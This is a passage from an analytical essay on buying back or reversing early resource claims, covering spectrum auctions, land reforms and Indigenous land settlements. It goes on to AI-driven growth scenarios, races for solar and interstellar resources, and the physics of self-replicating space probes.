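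This check, called repacking, had to satisfy about 2.6 million interference constraints among 2,990 American and Canadian stations. Newman and his co-authors, who built the software, report that it solved more than 95 percent of their test problems within the time allowed. When the software ran out of time, the FCC treated the station as one that would not fit. That kept the promise to the other stations but could freeze the station's price too early, leaving it higher than necessary.

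Mobile companies then bid for the cleared frequencies in a forward auction, in which prices rise. If their bids did not cover the payments to stations and the other costs, the FCC lowered its target and ran both auctions again.

| Stage | Target | Stations asked for | Mobile companies offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
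| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

Between the last two stages, the FCC cut its target by 24 megahertz and the stations' price fell by $30 billion, while the mobile companies offered almost as much as before. The last frequencies in the earlier targets had been extremely expensive to clear because the FCC had to buy stations in crowded areas, where it could buy few others instead.

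Bidding closed on March 30, 2017. According to the FCC's *Incentive Auction Closing and Channel Reassignment Public Notice* (2017), the winning bids for mobile licences totalled $19.77 billion. The 175 stations that sold, 8 percent of those eligible, received $10.05 billion. Up to $1.75 billion more would reimburse broadcasters and cable and satellite companies for the changes, and at least $7.3 billion would reduce the federal deficit. Next TV's *FCC Auction's Biggest TV Station Payout* reports that the largest payment to one station was $304 million.

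Viewers lost fewer programmes than one might expect from these numbers. Thirty of the sellers only moved to a less valuable part of the television band, and 133 planned to share another station's channel, according to TVNewsCheck's *FCC: Almost 1,000 Stations Will Have To Move*. 987 stations had to change channel, and the last did so in 2020. The FCC had first proposed the auction in 2010, so the process took ten years even though the sale was voluntary.

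### Holding out with more than one station

The 2012 law dealt with an owner who refused to sell their only station, but an owner of several could still raise the price by withholding one. In an example from Doraszelski and colleagues, three stations compete, and the remaining channels have room for only one. One firm owns two of the stations, worth 100 and 300 to it, and a second firm owns the third, worth 500 to it.

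If everyone bids honestly, the price falls from 900 to 500 and the second firm leaves. The first firm's two stations no longer fit, so it receives 500 for each and makes a profit of 600. But if it withdraws its station worth 300 at the start, the other two stations can't fit, so the FCC freezes them at 900. The first firm then sells only one station, but its profit rises to 800. The total payment rises from 1,000 to 1,800, and the station worth 500 goes off the air instead of the one worth 300.

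Doraszelski and colleagues estimated what each American station was worth and simulated the auction with and without such tactics. In the simulations, withholding stations from the auction raised payments by 42.4 percent when the target was 126 megahertz and by 13.5 percent when it was 84. If the lower figure applied to the real auction, withholding would account for about $1.2 billion of the $10.1 billion the stations received. Simulated payments were well below the actual ones, partly because the simulations assumed that all 2,194 eligible stations took part, when only 1,029 did. Chains entered 40 percent of their stations and independent owners entered 54 percent of theirs, which fits the theory, although chains may also have had better reasons to stay in television.

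### Paying satellite operators to move sooner

The FCC next turned to the C-band frequencies between 3.7 and 4.2 gigahertz, which satellite companies used mainly to deliver programmes to broadcasters. Seven of the eight such companies operating in 2018 told the FCC that they could fit all their services into 200 of the band's 500 megahertz, according to the D.C. Circuit (2020), the federal court that heard a challenge to the FCC's plan for the band. They could therefore give up the other 300 megahertz without ending any service.

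In 2020 the FCC reassigned 280 megahertz to mobile networks and left another 20 empty to prevent interference. It ordered the mobile companies that won the new licences to reimburse the satellite operators' moving costs, estimated at up to $5.2 billion. It also offered the operators $9.7 billion to finish part of the move by December 2021 and the rest by December 2023. According to SpaceNews, the later date was two years before the deadline that otherwise applied.

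The offer would take effect only if companies due at least 80 percent of the money accepted it. Intelsat was due $4.87 billion and SES $3.97 billion, according to Advanced Television's *Who will spend the FCC cash?* (2022), so either could have stopped it alone. But a company that refused would still have had to move two years later, without the bonus. Both accepted, and they finished moving in 2023, according to Via Satellite's *Intelsat and SES Complete C-Band Spectrum Clearing* (2023).

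The $9.7 billion paid for speed looks roughly equal to the value of the time saved. The auction of the cleared frequencies brought in $80.9 billion, and a buyer who discounts the future at 6.6 percent a year would lose $9.7 billion by waiting two years for something worth that much. The time saved may be worth somewhat less, because the first frequencies came free earlier. But the operators didn't have to receive all of that value. Their costs were already covered, and they might have accepted much less. The two commissioners who voted against the plan said the FCC had not justified the figure, according to Next TV's *Divided FCC Votes to Proceed with C-Band Auction*.

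### Paid for something they got free?

Other critics objected to paying the operators anything beyond their costs. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana complained in *Sen. Kennedy statement on FCC vote to give taxpayer money* that the companies "don't even own the airwaves they've been using". New America's *OTI Criticizes FCC Plan to Give Unnecessary $9.7 Billion Payoff* calls the payments an excessive windfall for companies that weren't fully using the band. The satellite operators, like the early television stations, hadn't bought their frequencies at auction.

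Kennedy described the cost as taxpayers' money, while New America said it would fall on the auction winners. Both are partly right, because a mobile company that knows it must pay $15 billion to clear a band will bid less for the licences, so the Treasury receives less.

Many television station owners had paid the original holder for the value of the licence, so cancelling it without compensation would have punished a later buyer. This weakens the argument against paying for licences that were first given away free. The argument is stronger where the first holder still has the licence, but even then a government that takes it back without payment may spend years in court. Congress and the FCC paid partly to avoid that delay.

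Buying out a claim can also lead to a second purchase. In July 2026 the FCC approved a plan to clear another 160 megahertz of the upper C-band, which satellite operators had kept in 2020. Broadband Breakfast's *Airline Rebates Could Reach $5.7 Billion After Upper C-Band Auction* (2026) puts the incentive payments at $6.3 billion, on top of $4 billion to $5 billion in moving costs. The incentives come to about $39 million per megahertz, compared with $32 million in 2020. SES, which has since bought Intelsat, is due 89 percent of the money. According to Advanced Television's *FCC explains C-band incentives* (2026), most of each operator's payment depends on meeting the first of two deadlines.

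Airlines hold no licence in the band, but some of their altimeters can't tolerate strong signals next to their own frequencies. The FCC expects the auction winners to pay $3.8 billion to $5.7 billion to replace those altimeters. In total, clearing these frequencies could cost $14 billion to $17 billion.

### Land reform by purchase, seizure and claim

Governments have moved far more land than spectrum, usually with less regard for the holder's consent. Three well-known reforms differ in almost every respect:

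| | Japan | Zimbabwe | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1946–50 | From 2000 | Since 1994 |
| Method | Forced sale at a fixed price | Seizure | Claims for land lost since 1913 |
| Land moved | About 1.9 million hectares | Roughly 8 to 10 million hectares | Between 3 and 4 million hectares |
| Who bore most of the cost | Landlords, through inflation | Farm owners and workers | Taxpayers |

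Under American occupation, the Japanese government bought all the farmland of absentee landlords and most of what resident landlords rented out beyond about one hectare, then sold it to the tenants. The share of farmland under tenancy fell from nearly half to about a tenth. The landlords had not acquired their land in a rush, so the reform shows only how fast a determined state can transfer land.

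In its land reform, Japan's government compensated landlords, but at prices fixed before a severe inflation. If a landlord was owed 100 and prices rose tenfold before he could spend it, he received 10 in real terms. The reform was therefore closer to seizure than its legal form suggests.

Farm output grew quickly in the following decade, when farmers were also getting more fertilizer, better seed and machinery. Admirers of the reform often credit it with the growth, but most tenants kept working the same small plots after they became owners, so the reform changed who received the rent more than how people farmed. Later limits on buying and renting farmland helped keep the plots small, much as lottery boundaries did in Georgia.

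Zimbabwe's land conflict goes back to a rush. In 1890 Cecil Rhodes's company sent a column to occupy the territory and promised each member a 3,000-acre farm and 15 gold claims. At independence in 1980, about 6,000 white farmers held some 15 million hectares. Over the next twenty years the government redistributed about 3.5 million hectares, most of it bought from willing sellers. In 2000, veterans of the independence war and others began to occupy farms, and the government made the seizures official. It accepted a duty to pay for buildings and other improvements, but not for the land. In 2020 it agreed to pay $3.5 billion, but by 2025 it had made only small first payments.

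Tobacco, Zimbabwe's main export crop, fell from about 237 million kilograms in 2000 to under 50 million in 2008. By 2018 the harvest had passed its 2000 level, and small farmers grew much of it. Critics of the land seizures blame the collapse on the loss of secure title, which also left farmers unable to borrow against their land. Defenders point to drought, hyperinflation and price controls. Timing alone can't separate these causes, because the seizures both coincided with the economic crisis and contributed to it. The recovery shows that small farms could grow the crop, but it didn't make up for a decade of lost output, and several hundred thousand farm workers had lost jobs or homes.

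South Africa handled land restitution through courts and negotiation. People who had lost land through racial laws since 1913 could claim it back, and they had lodged about 80,000 claims by the deadline at the end of 1998. The state usually bought the land at or near its market price. Many claimants, especially in cities, took cash instead, so the area of land transferred understates the number of claims settled. Small budgets, missing records and rival claims to the same farm all slowed the process. Parliament reopened it to new claims in 2014, but the Constitutional Court stopped those claims two years later because the old ones were still unsettled.

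The effect of land reform on South African farm output is even harder to establish. National production has grown since 1994, but mostly on farms that did not change hands. In 2010 the minister responsible said that nine in ten of the transferred farms were no longer productive. Newspapers repeated the figure for years, although no proper survey supported it.

### Money the Sioux won't take

In the United States, Congress set up the Indian Claims Commission in 1946 to hear tribes' claims for land and other losses. It could award money but not return land, and it generally valued land at the date of the taking, without interest. By the time it closed in 1978, it had awarded about $800 million. One of its last awards gave the Sioux almost $44 million for land ceded in 1868. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Award For Sioux Lands Is Not Settlement Of Black Hills Claim* (1978) stressed that this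 award did not settle their best-known claim, which was to the Black Hills.

The Sioux claim arose from a gold rush in the Black Hills of South Dakota, which an 1868 treaty had reserved for them. Prospectors poured in after an army expedition reported gold in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award for the taking. Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* lists $17.1 million for the land and $88 million in interest, compounded at 5 percent. But $88 million is what 5 percent simple interest produces over 103 years. Compound interest would have brought the total to about $2.6 billion, so the use of simple interest left the Sioux bearing most of the cost of the delay.

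The tribes refused the money. Taking it could forfeit every claim to the hills, the lawyer Mario Gonzalez explained in an episode of the Heart of All Oral History Project excerpted by South Dakota's public broadcaster, SDPB (2022). The award has stayed in a government account, and its present size is uncertain. SDPB put it at $2 billion, while *Black Hills holy lands still not for sale* (Nauman 2025) reports speculation that the interest exceeds $1 billion. The president of the Oglala Sioux opposed a journalist's request to make the accounts public.

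Some Sioux disagreed with the refusal. In 2009, 19 members of eight tribes sued to have the money distributed, but a court dismissed the case (Red Lodge, 2011, *Lawsuit over Black Hills trust fund dismissed*). For more than forty years, the tribes' governments have found no sum enough to make up for the loss, even though many of their members are poor. This conflicts with an assumption economists often make, that some payment will make up for any loss.

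### Buying back shares of a field

A later American program returned land to tribes by buying it from individual Native owners, not by taking it from the descendants of settlers. About 90 million acres had passed out of tribal hands when the government divided reservations into separate farms. The farms that remained in Native ownership passed to heirs in shares over generations, until some fields had hundreds of owners.

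The settlement of a lawsuit led by Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet Tribe, provided $1.9 billion to buy such shares at fair market value and transfer them to tribes. The Department of the Interior's *Ten Years of Restoring Land and Building Trust* (2023) reports that the program paid $1.69 billion between 2012 and 2022 for more than a million shares, equal to 2.97 million acres. The program made offers to 163,763 people, who accepted 31 percent of the offers.

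At that rate, a field with ten owners who decide independently has about one chance in 130,000 of selling as a whole. Tribes gained or increased ownership in more than 51,000 tracts, but came to own only 1,916 entirely. A majority interest is still useful because it is enough to approve a lease on tracts with twenty or more owners. Tribes reached a majority in about 20,000 tracts.

The program's larger difficulty was that shares kept dividing. It started with 2.9 million shares available for purchase and bought 1.07 million, yet 2.4 million remained at the end. Inheritance and other changes had apparently added more than half a million. The department predicts that the total will pass its old level within 15 years unless the purchases continue. The program also left out nearly two thirds of the places with divided land. In 2009, an official had estimated that solving the problem would cost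 $6 billion to $8 billion.

New Zealand negotiates with whole Māori groups, so it does not have to find every heir. Since 1985 a tribunal has been able to examine breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi going back to 1840, when Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed it. A typical settlement contains an apology, money and some land that the government still owns. Private owners keep their land, which made the settlements easier to pass but leaves much of the lost land unavailable.

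Two large groups, Waikato-Tainui and Ngāi Tahu, settled in 1995 and 1998 for NZ$170 million each. Each had reason to fear that groups that waited would get better terms, so their agreements promised extra payments if the total for all settlements passed NZ$1 billion in 1994 money, which it later did. The clause dealt with a form of the hold-out problem by making it safer to settle early. The payments were still a small fraction of what the groups had lost.

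### What made reversal easier

The number of holders matters mainly when each of them has to consent. A small number is then easier to negotiate with, though each holder has more power to refuse. Having few holders helped in the C-band, where an agreement with two companies was enough. Japan did not need owners' consent for its land reform, and it took land from about two million of them in a few years.

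Early claims were also easier to undo when the holder's right could be split. A television station could keep its audience while giving up its channel, or share a channel with a nearby station. A satellite company could fit its services into less of the band. The Sioux, by contrast, want the Black Hills, which have no equivalent elsewhere.

Buyers and holders could agree on a price when the new use was worth more than the old one. In the final stage of the incentive auction, mobile companies offered nearly twice what the stations wanted, so both sides could gain and the Treasury could take a share. The Native land program had a fixed fund and no buyers like the mobile companies, so it stopped when its time ran out. Where there was no surplus to share, claims could be reversed only if someone accepted a loss. Japan could impose that loss in an orderly way because an occupying army supported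 its officials. Zimbabwe had the force to remove farmers but neither the money to compensate them nor the institutions to make the new holders' titles secure.

These cases probably make reversal look easier than it is. Successful programs leave published prices, acreages and a final report, but a negotiation that one owner blocked may leave no record. The first three stages of the incentive auction are a rare exception, because the FCC recorded what each side had wanted even though those stages failed.

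The prospect of a buyback can also attract new claimants. After the FCC announced its auction, private equity firms bought television stations, often several in one city. The firms sold 40 percent of these stations in the auction, usually at a substantial profit, and most of the rest soon afterwards at a loss.

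## Could AI set off new rushes? Growth models and scenarios

The reversals in the last section took at least about five years. At the pace of recent decades, a country's output grows by roughly an eighth in that time, so a government loses little by waiting. If output doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold, and a claimant who had taken the best new resources at the start might be too powerful to buy out five years later.

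### From faster research to a race for resources

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, explains how AI could cause such growth and why a race might follow. An intelligence explosion is a hypothesized period of very fast technical progress driven by AI that improves AI.

Better software cuts the computing power needed to run an AI model of a given quality about tenfold a year, while the available computing power grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these multiply the number of AI researchers the world could run by about 25 each year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent. This faster growth matters little while AI does a small part of the research, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match the whole human research effort within two decades.

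They estimate that fitting a century of progress into ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold, far above that requirement. However, the allowance for experiments is a guess, and extra thinking may not help much where researchers have to wait for results.

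Faster research would then speed up industry. Factories today need human workers, so the supply of workers limits how fast industry can grow. If AI could control robots that do manual work, factories could build more robots and factories without waiting for more workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could then double every few years, or even every few months.

Growth on that scale would make many resources worth taking at about the same time. People now use energy equal to about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Solar farms on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times as much, and solar farms in space could supply far more. Past rushes for gold, radio frequencies and domain names came separately, often decades apart, so latecomers to one could hope for the next.

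In the last step, a country or company with a brief lead takes these resources before others can compete for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and still draws power from that land. But the expansion took more than three centuries, and people already lived on much of the land. The example is better evidence that territory can preserve an advantage than that a short lead is enough to seize territory.

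### What a leader might take

The table lists MacAskill and Moorhouse's main candidates, along with an obstacle to each claim.

| Resource | How a leader might take it | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Rare earths and semiconductor materials | Secure supplies before rivals see their importance | Other deposits exist |
| Sites for power stations | Buy land or exclusive rights early | The local government can tax or reclaim them |
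| The high seas | Build huge solar farms | No country can own the area |
| Inventions | File patents on an unprecedented scale | Patents expire, and other countries may not enforce them |
| Space | Build there first | The Outer Space Treaty forbids appropriation |

Minerals and power sites on land usually have an owner or a government in charge, so a leader would have to buy them and would race to do so before the price rises. First possession applies more directly to the high seas and space, where a leader could make a de facto claim by filling an area with equipment.

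MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves note that people have used only a tiny fraction of the accessible iron, copper, aluminium and silicon, which weakens the case for a mineral rush. A leader might still profit from controlling existing mines, because rivals would need time to open others.

Energy use on Earth has a firmer limit. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on the planet, their heat would warm it by tens of degrees. That much power is about 5,000 times present energy use, a level we would reach in a little over 12 years if energy use doubled every year. Fast growth would therefore give industry a strong reason to move into space.

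### How fast could factories copy themselves?

The most detailed recent estimate comes from Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder used US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium. He then calculated how fast the whole system could grow if it also built its own robot workers.

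He finds that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows more slowly mainly because extra factories are useless without people to staff them, so it consumes about four fifths of what it makes.

Robots add little to the cost. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, though it can't yet replace a factory worker.

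*The industrial explosion* also projects robot factories that copy themselves about once a year, after a stage in which AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold within a few years. The tenfold figure combines three rough guesses: workers become twice as productive, organizations run three times as well, and there are twice as many manual workers. Multiplied together, these give 12.

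Both estimates describe what could happen after AI can do nearly all human work. Binder says current systems aren't close to that. His tables are also nine years old, and he assumes no new technology, which probably makes his growth rate too low if AGI arrives.

The evidence from 2026 shows rising demand for the resources such an economy would use, as in the requests for power and orbits described earlier, but not factories multiplying on their own. At its recent growth rate, even Starlink's satellite fleet would take more than five years to double.

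Experts disagree about how much AI will speed up growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) weighed nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Binder mentions a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add only about 1 percent to US output over a decade. He objects that this estimate essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. His criticism is fair, but it doesn't establish that AI will reach the level his own calculation requires.

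### Would 60 percent of output win 60 percent of space?

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) asks whether the leading country could dominate through growth alone. One of his arguments is that it could take unclaimed resources, above all the Sun's energy. He says less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth. This is correct, since the Earth's size and distance from the Sun imply about one part in 2.2 billion, though MacAskill and Moorhouse give two billionths. A country that captured most of the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone on Earth combined.

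Davidson asks whether a country could take nearly all of the new resources without already being dominant. If the United States produced 60 percent of the world's output, it might be able to take only 60 percent of them. Other countries would have strong reason to take the remaining 40 percent, especially if they expected to be powerless otherwise. In that case the rush would not change the balance of power.

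Even a proportional division of resources could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose one country reaches 90 percent of world output because it has better technology. Once it runs out of things to invent, the others can catch up by copying its technology. But if it has already taken 90 percent of the solar system's resources, copying won't give them an equal share.

To widen its lead, the leader has to take more than its share of output. Davidson thinks first-mover advantages might make this possible, but he leaves the question open.

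### What a head start is worth

The answer depends largely on how long the leader's head start is compared with the time output takes to double. Suppose two equal competitors have the same doubling time, T, but one begins h years before the other. When the second begins, the first has already doubled h/T times, so it is ahead by a ratio of

2^(h/T)

The ratio then stays the same, because both grow at the same rate. A one-year head start gives a lead of 2 to 1 with yearly doubling. With monthly doubling, the leader doubles twelve times before its rival starts, so the lead is 4,096 to 1. By the same reasoning, Binder says that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production.

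In Davidson's example, the leader also starts out 1.5 times as large as its rival (60 to 40). If both sides expand until nothing is left to claim, the leader's final advantage is 1.5 × 2^(h/T). The table shows the results.

| Doubling time | Lead from one year's head start, if the sides are equal | Share won by the 60% country with one year's head start | Head start it needs to win 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
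| 30 years | 1.02 to 1 | 61% | 78 years |
| 4 years | 1.19 to 1 | 64% | 10 years |
| 1 year | 2 to 1 | 75% | 2.6 years |
| 3 months | 16 to 1 | 96% | 8 months |
| 1 month | 4,096 to 1 | 99.98% | 11 weeks |

If neither side gets a head start, the side with 60 percent of output wins 60 percent of the resources, however fast both grow. But a delay that would hardly matter in today's economy becomes decisive when output doubles every month. The side with 40 percent of output could match the larger side by starting seven months early if output doubled every year, or 18 days early if it doubled every month.

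Davidson applies similar arithmetic to a single company. If it somehow acquired $1 trillion of machines and buildings and doubled them every month for nine months, it would own $512 trillion worth, more than his estimate of about $400 trillion for the rest of the world. If they doubled yearly instead, it would have only $1.7 trillion after the same nine months. He first thought monthly doubling was unlikely soon after AGI, but later added that a company might have more advanced AI by then, which would make it more plausible.

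The early stages would probably be much slower. According to Binder, if AGI arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, because the machines that make machines are scarce. A one-year head start in that first period gives a lead of only 1.19 to 1, as in the second row of the table.

Space is also large enough that rivals would have time to respond if output doubled every year. Going from using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth to using all the energy the Sun emits takes 31 doublings, which is 31 years at that rate but only about two and a half years if output doubles monthly.

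### A race to surround the Sun

Taking most of the Sun's energy would require a vast number of solar collectors in orbit around it, called a Dyson swarm. In unpublished work, one researcher has modelled a race for this energy as the second stage of a three-stage scenario. In the first stage, someone may gain control of the Earth through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the contest moves to the Sun's energy, and then to other stars.

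In the model, machines mine asteroids and turn the material into collectors, which power more mining. The first mover's collecting area grows to about 80 times its starting size after four years and about 150 times after five, which implies a doubling time of roughly eight months. The researcher estimates that a complete swarm would take 20 to 60 years, but this range is a personal judgement.

Suppose the first mover starts with $500 million of equipment and a rival notices four years later. To match the collectors already in place, the rival would need to start with 80 times as much, or $40 billion. That is about half of what mobile companies paid for the American C-band frequencies, so a large government could afford it, though it might not be able to build and launch everything in time. After ten years of doubling every eight months, catching up would cost more than $16 trillion.

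The scenario has serious weaknesses. Any rival with the same technology could make the same calculation and would have little reason to wait four years. The researcher suggests that a company might disguise the early work as ordinary asteroid mining, but gives this only about a 20 percent chance of working, and even then not for long. Much of the necessary technology doesn't exist, and developing it would take a project larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide.

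Arriving first might not secure the sunlight either. A latecomer could put its collectors closer to the Sun and shade those farther out, as a new tower on a lunar ridge could shade an older one. Competitors might then keep moving inward until their equipment could not withstand the heat. And if industry can copy itself in space, it can presumably do so on Earth, so the contest might be decided there before anyone mined an asteroid.

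### Copying, trade and force

The formula assumes that both sides grow at the same rate, but followers often grow faster. Japan and China caught up partly by adopting technology others had developed. Suppose the leader's output doubles every year, while a follower who starts a year later copies its methods and doubles every ten months. The follower draws level six years after the leader began, when the leader has grown 64-fold. If free resources run out before then, the leader keeps the larger share, but if they last longer, the follower can overtake it.

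Davidson thinks technology would spread quickly unless a government made a large, coordinated effort to stop it. An American AI company would need the world's factories, most of which are outside the United States. Its AI might direct workers in Germany to build robots in German plants, which would leave the new robots in Germany. Blocking such deals would cost the company revenue that a Chinese competitor might collect. An American-led group might still try to stop the spread, for example by extending existing controls on chip exports.

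This argument is strongest if followers can use AI nearly as good as the leader's. If they can't, their engineers have to take the leader's new machines apart and understand them at human speed. By the time they succeed, the leader might have replaced those machines with better ones.

Dependence on trade also limits a leader, because no country can make advanced semiconductors alone. In one of Davidson's examples, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, so a leader with more than half the total keeps its share. But the leader could lose more than its rivals if the rest of the world kept the suppliers of an essential machine.

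Bottlenecks within a country seem less likely to stop growth. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes they could learn the remaining task, which may be difficult if it takes years of training. He also notes that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in mineral prices would do little to slow growth.

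Other countries might use force instead. Davidson deliberately leaves this out of his analysis. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that producing twice as much as a rival could bring a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. But the United States already has a far larger economy than Russia and still can't dictate to it, because Russia could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a leading country would have to neutralize the rival's nuclear weapons as well as outproduce it.

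The leader might also try to stop others from reaching space. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* finds that stronger shielding could protect rockets from debris without adding too much weight, but it doesn't rule out better ways to block launches. If such a method worked, it would make a short head start permanent, even at ordinary growth rates.

### Agreements that wait for a threshold

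MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing on limits before anyone knows who will lead. Countries could ban certain claims in space or require United Nations approval. The limits could take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's. AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers could be a sign that an intelligence explosion had begun.

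A delayed limit imposes little burden now and gives companies no immediate reason to oppose it. It also takes advantage of uncertainty about who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future resources to a 20 percent chance of everything, but once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to share.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill also suggests agreements that expire unless countries renew them, since nobody yet knows how best to divide space. He cites Intelsat, the international satellite network, which began under interim terms. Negotiations for permanent terms began after five years, and those terms took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But if output doubled every year, the economy would grow 512-fold in those nine years.

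The main objection is that the limits would apply just when breaking them had become most profitable. Binder argues that even if the United States and China both gave up automated industry, some other country would eventually accept the profits. MacAskill has a similar worry that a country might break an agreement to slow AI development and overtake the other before being caught. He thinks cooperation is easier when countries can watch each other and respond repeatedly. This favours limits on physical resources, because large construction in space would be easier to see than a change in software.

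The Moon Agreement already has a kind of threshold, because its members must set up a system to govern mining only when mining is about to become feasible. But most of the countries able to mine never joined, and a new agreement could fail the same way before its threshold was reached.

The time countries have to act after the 1 percent trigger would also depend heavily on how fast the space economy grows. Suppose Earth's economy stays the same size and countries check the figure once a year. If the space economy has just reached 1 percent of Earth's at one check, by the next it will be at 2 percent if it doubles yearly, but 41 times the size of Earth's if it doubles monthly. Annual checks might therefore be enough to manage slow growth, but not the fast growth that makes a short head start decisive.

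Binder's work suggests another problem with measuring the threshold in money. He expects machine-made goods to become so cheap that the value of output would be a poor measure of how much an economy could build. A company might control enormous amounts of energy in space while its recorded output remained below 1 percent of Earth's. A limit based on power or collecting area would be harder to evade. Under either measure, the agreement would have to cover resources taken before the threshold was reached, or it would reward claimants for rushing to take them first.

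## Self-replicating space probes: physical calculations and proposals

Limits on claims inside the solar system would not apply beyond it. The Milky Way alone has more than 100 billion stars, and a claimant might try to reach them with self-replicating probes. Each probe would land on an asteroid or planet, build copies of itself from local material and send them on. If every probe made two copies, 37 rounds of copying would produce more than 130 billion probes, and the claimant would have to pay for only the first few.

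Nobody has built a machine like this. Known physics fixes some of its costs quite precisely, but most of the engineering is guesswork.

### From Mercury to other galaxies

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published the paper *Eternity in Six Hours*, named for the time the Sun would take to supply the energy for their plan. Machines would dismantle Mercury and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors would power launchers that fired probes at every reachable galaxy. Each probe that arrived would copy itself, and the copies would spread to that galaxy's stars. Sandberg (2018) explains in *Space races* that he and Armstrong meant to prove this was physically possible, not to find the fastest way of doing it.

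| Step | Known physics | Assumed engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Mercury has far more mass than the probes need | Machines that can take a planet apart largely by themselves |
| Energy | The Sun gives off about 3.8×10^26 joules a second | Collectors that catch much of it |
| Launch | The energy a probe needs to reach a given speed | Launchers that get it there intact |
| Slowing down | The fuel needed with a given engine | Engines far better than any now in use |
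| Copying | Living cells copy themselves, so copying is possible | A machine that makes all its own parts from rock |

Copying is the least certain step. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* describes a way to print neural network circuits from materials like those in asteroids, and calls the wider technology "under development and imminent". But this method would make only one of a probe's difficult parts. Binder's estimate of how fast factories could multiply drew on 402 industries, and a probe would have to carry a compact substitute for many of them. Aeon's *Cosmic expansion is a given. Who inherits the cosmos is not* says engineers should be able to solve the problems, but admits that it passes over major ones. The size of a working probe is also very uncertain, with payloads in the 2013 paper ranging from 500 tonnes to less than a millionth of a gram.

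If self-replicating probes are easy to build, an older civilization could have filled the galaxy with them long ago, yet nobody has found one. Earlier writers made this argument about a single galaxy, and Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) reports that the astronomer David Kipping has extended it to probes that travel between galaxies. The absence of probes could mean that there are no other civilizations, or that the machines are much harder to build than the calculations suggest.

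### Fourteen seconds of sunlight

Suppose someone sends out 10 billion probes of 1 kilogram each at 99 percent of the speed of light. The energy of motion of a mass m at speed v is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

At that speed γ is about 7.09, so the probes need 5.5×10^27 joules in total. The Sun gives off that much in 14 seconds, so the claim that such a launch would take less than a minute of the Sun's output is correct, but the sender would first have to surround the Sun with collectors. At its present rate of energy use, humanity would take about nine million years to use the same amount.

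The 14 seconds also assume a perfect launcher. One that wasted 99 percent of its energy would need 24 minutes.

Slowing down matters much more. A probe that brakes with a rocket has to carry the fuel, and the launcher has to accelerate the fuel too. For each kilogram that arrives, the launch mass in kilograms is at least

e^((c/u)·artanh(v/c))

where u is the speed of the rocket's exhaust. With a perfect engine that turned matter entirely into light, 14 kilograms would have to set out for each kilogram that arrived, and the Sun would need a little over three minutes. Sandberg gives a fusion rocket an exhaust speed of 11.9 percent of light speed. The launch mass is then 4.6 billion kilograms for each kilogram that arrives, and the energy comes to about 2,000 years of the Sun's entire output.

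At half the speed of light, the same fusion rocket needs a launch mass of only about 100 kilograms, and 37 seconds of the Sun's output could power all 10 billion launches. So the low-energy version of the plan requires either much slower probes or a much better way to brake. A magnetic sail might slow a probe by pushing against the thin gas between the stars, and on the longest journeys the expansion of the universe would slow a coasting probe.

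Dust is another danger. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain weighing about an eighth of a microgram would hit with enough energy to break every chemical bond in a 1-kilogram diamond probe. Typical interstellar grains are around 100,000 times lighter, but astronomers don't know how many heavy ones there are. If each probe would hit an average of five dangerous grains on its way, the sender would need about 150 probes for one to get through.

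### Leaving first and arriving first

If a probe leaves for a distant star at half the speed of light, a rival probe launched ten years later at 99 percent of light speed will pass it about 10 light years from home and reach everything beyond that point first.

The table shows how long a faster probe can wait on the ground and still arrive first.

| Distance | 99% of light speed beats 50% if it leaves within | 99.9% beats 99% if it leaves within |
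|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 9.9 years | 33 days |
| 1,000 light years | 990 years | 9 years |
| 100,000 light years | 99,000 years | 910 years |
| 2 million light years | 2 million years | 18,200 years |

If both sides have fast probes, the first to launch wins the race to nearby destinations, but over long distances the faster probe wins. For a journey of a billion light years, according to Sandberg, it's worth waiting a year to gain one billionth of the speed of light. Competitors who expect their technology to improve therefore have good reason to delay launching.

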